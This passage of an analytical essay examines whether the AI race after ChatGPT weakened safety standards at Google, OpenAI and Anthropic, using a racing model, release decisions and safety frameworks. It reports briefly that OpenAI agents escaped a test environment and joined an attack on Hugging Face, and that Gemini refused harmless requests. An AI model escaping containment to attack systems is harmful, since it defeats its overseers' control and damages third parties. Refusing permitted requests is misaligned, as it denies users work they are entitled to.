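The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from late January, describes similar pressure at Meta. The Post interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. One said that Meta's employees had recently shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. This is the best early evidence that the pressure reached beyond Google, but the Post did not report that Meta had agreed. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the priority was still "to make the right decisions". The Post relied on the Times for Google's code red and Green Lane, so its story does not confirm them independently.

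Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had joined Google in 2013, gave the argument its most prominent support when he left in the spring of 2023. He told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and that the big companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop. On Twitter he added that Google had "acted very responsibly" and that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton evidently blamed the competition more than the company. He was also worried about a much larger danger than those in the slides. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post story from that May, describes his warnings about very intelligent AI escaping human control.

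### The race model

Huang and Hinton's argument does not depend on Google. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, but none gains ground because its rivals do the same. The paper's example is the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant compares the problem to the past conduct of the car and chemical industries.

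Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report later published in the journal *AI & Society*. Economists still draw on it, for example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

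Suppose that firm A has a capability of 0.9 and firm B has 0.6, that both know this, and that *e* is 0.5. If both choose perfect safety, A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.4, so A wins without any risk of disaster. A's victory is worth 0.5 to B. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, and that win would be worth nearly 0.7 to it. A therefore has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, which tempts B to cut further. This stops when A's safety is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Both firms then score 0.3, and A wins the tie because it is more capable. Losing is now worth 0.3 to B (half of 0.6), and B would gain nothing by undercutting A again. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 40%, and both firms are worse off than at perfect safety.

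With two firms, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. If A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Google's case fits this part of the model well. Before ChatGPT, Google could believe that it was far ahead and that it lost little by keeping LaMDA from the public. Then a rival appeared to have caught up, and within weeks Google was speeding up its reviews, although LaMDA still had the same faults. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and competitors can learn about a chatbot's capabilities once anyone can try it.

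The model fits Google's case less well in other respects. Its race is won once and for good, whereas chatbot makers compete again with every release. A company that expects to keep selling chatbots therefore has a reason to protect its reputation. The only failure in the model is a disaster that leaves every team with nothing, but Bard's mistakes affected individual users and Alphabet's share price, and Google could correct them afterwards. In the model, a team can become safer only by slowing down, but Google reduced Bard's risks by limiting who could use it and still met its deadline, or came close.

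### The case that Google had been too cautious

Even if ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour, the change may have been for the better. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later left to start a rival AI company, denied that Google had been cautious. He told the Post that its leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Timnit Gebru, who wanted more restraint from Google, similarly thought the company had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT gave it one. She said that the people who warned of harm inside Google "were never empowered to begin with". Suleyman and Gebru had little else in common as critics, which makes their agreement more persuasive. If they were right, Google's old standard was partly a by-product of its dominance in search, and users lost less protection in 2023 than Huang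 supposed.

Supporters of early release also argue that it makes products safer. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that OpenAI had spent two years getting feedback on its language models from "a crowd of humans", for instance by having them mark poor answers with a thumbs down. Google had paid people to test LaMDA, but a much larger public will ask questions that no tester thinks of. Some researchers therefore think the only way to learn a system's real harms is to deal with the predictable ones and then release it.

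User feedback works best for faults that users notice. Someone who believes a false answer may well give it a thumbs up. Noam Shazeer, by then running his own chatbot company, told the Post that his first use of such feedback raised engagement by more than 30%, but engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, not whether its answers are true.

Caution has drawbacks too. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's chatbot Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject when a user asked about religion. Yet Blenderbot still made racist comments after its release in August 2022, despite Meta's restrictions.

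The best point in Google's favour is that the harms in the slides were ordinary. Courts already deal with copyright and privacy, and a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, as Meta did with its science model Galactica in November 2022, three days after releasing it. When a company can undo most of the harm, it makes sense to accept more risk and fix faults as they appear. The same policy would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because withdrawing the model would not undo an attack.

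The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of Google's caution before ChatGPT was justified. Events since then offer a partial test. If Google dropped only excess caution, it should have stayed strict where the possible harm was severe, but if competition weakens standards in general, Google's standards should have weakened there too.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google changed Bard's name to Gemini and gave it an image generator that could draw people. Users soon got it to produce racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era, and Google stopped it from drawing people about three weeks after the feature's introduction. Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also come to refuse more requests than Google intended, including some harmless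 ones. Pichai told employees that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes including better launch processes.

Google's tests missed a fault that the public found within days, as one would expect of a company in a hurry. But the fault came from a clumsy attempt to prevent bias, which is hard to describe as a lack of caution. The harm was mostly embarrassment, and Google could stop it at once. Raghavan's explanation doesn't show that Google skipped a test because of a competitor, so the episode is better evidence about the quality of Google's testing than about the race.

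### Safety rules that mention rivals

Google's rules for severe harms are a better test. Since 2024 Google has published a Frontier Safety Framework, which identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes how it will respond if a model acquires them. The framework allows Google to consider what rival models already offer when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

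There is a sound reason for this, since one more model that offers dangerous help adds little danger if anyone can get the same help from a competitor's model. But the reasoning is risky when every company adopts it, because the first to release a dangerous capability makes it easier for the others to justify following. Some Google employees had reasoned similarly when they defended Bard as safer than competing chatbots.

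OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

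This is hard to reconcile with Altman's pledge in January 2023 that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful. He made no exception for what competitors might do. The clause permits OpenAI to do what Altman had criticised Google for planning, though it does not prove that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard.

Anthropic, a company known for its emphasis on safety, went further in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) calls the company's policy revision a "recalibration" and quotes the new policy, under which Anthropic will delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely resembles the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

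All three companies wrote these rules for catastrophic harms and made their caution depend partly on their rivals. The rules are therefore stronger evidence for the race argument than Google's slides, which concerned lesser harms and, as far as Grant's account shows, did not mention competitors as a reason. However, outsiders can check whether a company keeps to a published condition, which they can't do with an internal slide.

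By September 2026, some of the industry's researchers were speaking more harshly than Huang had. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one of them, Jacob Coxon, who wrote of two leading companies that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Both objected to developing more powerful AI, whereas Google's slides dealt only with releasing AI.

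### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own code red after Google released its model Gemini 3. According to Futurism, Altman told employees in a memo that a more powerful reasoning model could be ready as early as the following week and that work on advertising and shopping agents would wait. OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Low (2025), who reposted a news report, adds that OpenAI planned another model for January and would end the code red after that.

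Altman's memo resembles Google's response to ChatGPT three years earlier, when Pichai moved teams onto AI products. Both companies moved people and money, which a company can do without changing its standards for release, so the code red alone does not show that Altman broke his pledge. It also suits the idea of a race with a single finish poorly, since OpenAI, which had alarmed Google in 2022, was now worried about Google. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reports that Altman expected to declare a code red "maybe twice a year for a long time".

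### Moving the responsibility team

Google has also moved its reviewers several times. In January 2024, Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that the Responsible Innovation team, then part of the global affairs division, had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

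In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the move, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. A few asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

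Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, promised that it would keep its area of work, staffing, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news report. If Google keeps these promises, the move may have little effect. But in 2024 Google argued that such teams do better close to the developers, and it has not explained why this no longer applies.

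The transfer's link to competition is weak. The Journal described it as part of a wider integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google, and a company could have many reasons for that. The transfer is more relevant to whether people who object to a release can get their objection to those who decide, another question that remained after Bard.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, but did not release it to the public. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that outside Google only members of its Fairwind Program could use the model. The programme had signed up more than 650 organisations that defend computer systems against attack. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at this level required "a phased approach". Google was taking part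 in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, and said it was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons development.

Such risks had already become real. In July, as Blueprint for Free Speech recounts, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

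Google held Argon back even though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 eight days earlier and Argon beat its competitors on most of the benchmarks that Google published. A company that cared only about keeping up would have put it on sale at once. The decision is good evidence that Google could still delay a product when it thought the possible harm was severe, as the more favourable reading of its conduct in 2023 would predict. But the restriction applied only to people outside the company. Thousands of Google's employees were already using Argon, and its internal teams had a version without the safeguards against cyberattacks.

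The delay was also short, at 13 days. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Google had said only that wider access would come "soon". On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach to the model's safety.

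Thirteen days is enough time to fix specific faults that testers have found, and Google may have done much of that work before September. But it is very little time to learn how people might misuse a new model. Google did not break its promise, since it had planned a phased release from the start. It is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether its engineers had finished the safeguards or its executives had decided to stop waiting.

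According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers and businesses could pay for access to Argon from the first day of its wider release. Subscribers to the Google AI Pro and Ultra plans also got it that day in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google's search engine. Google had been far slower to bring AI-written answers to search in 2023, when it limited them to volunteers in three countries.
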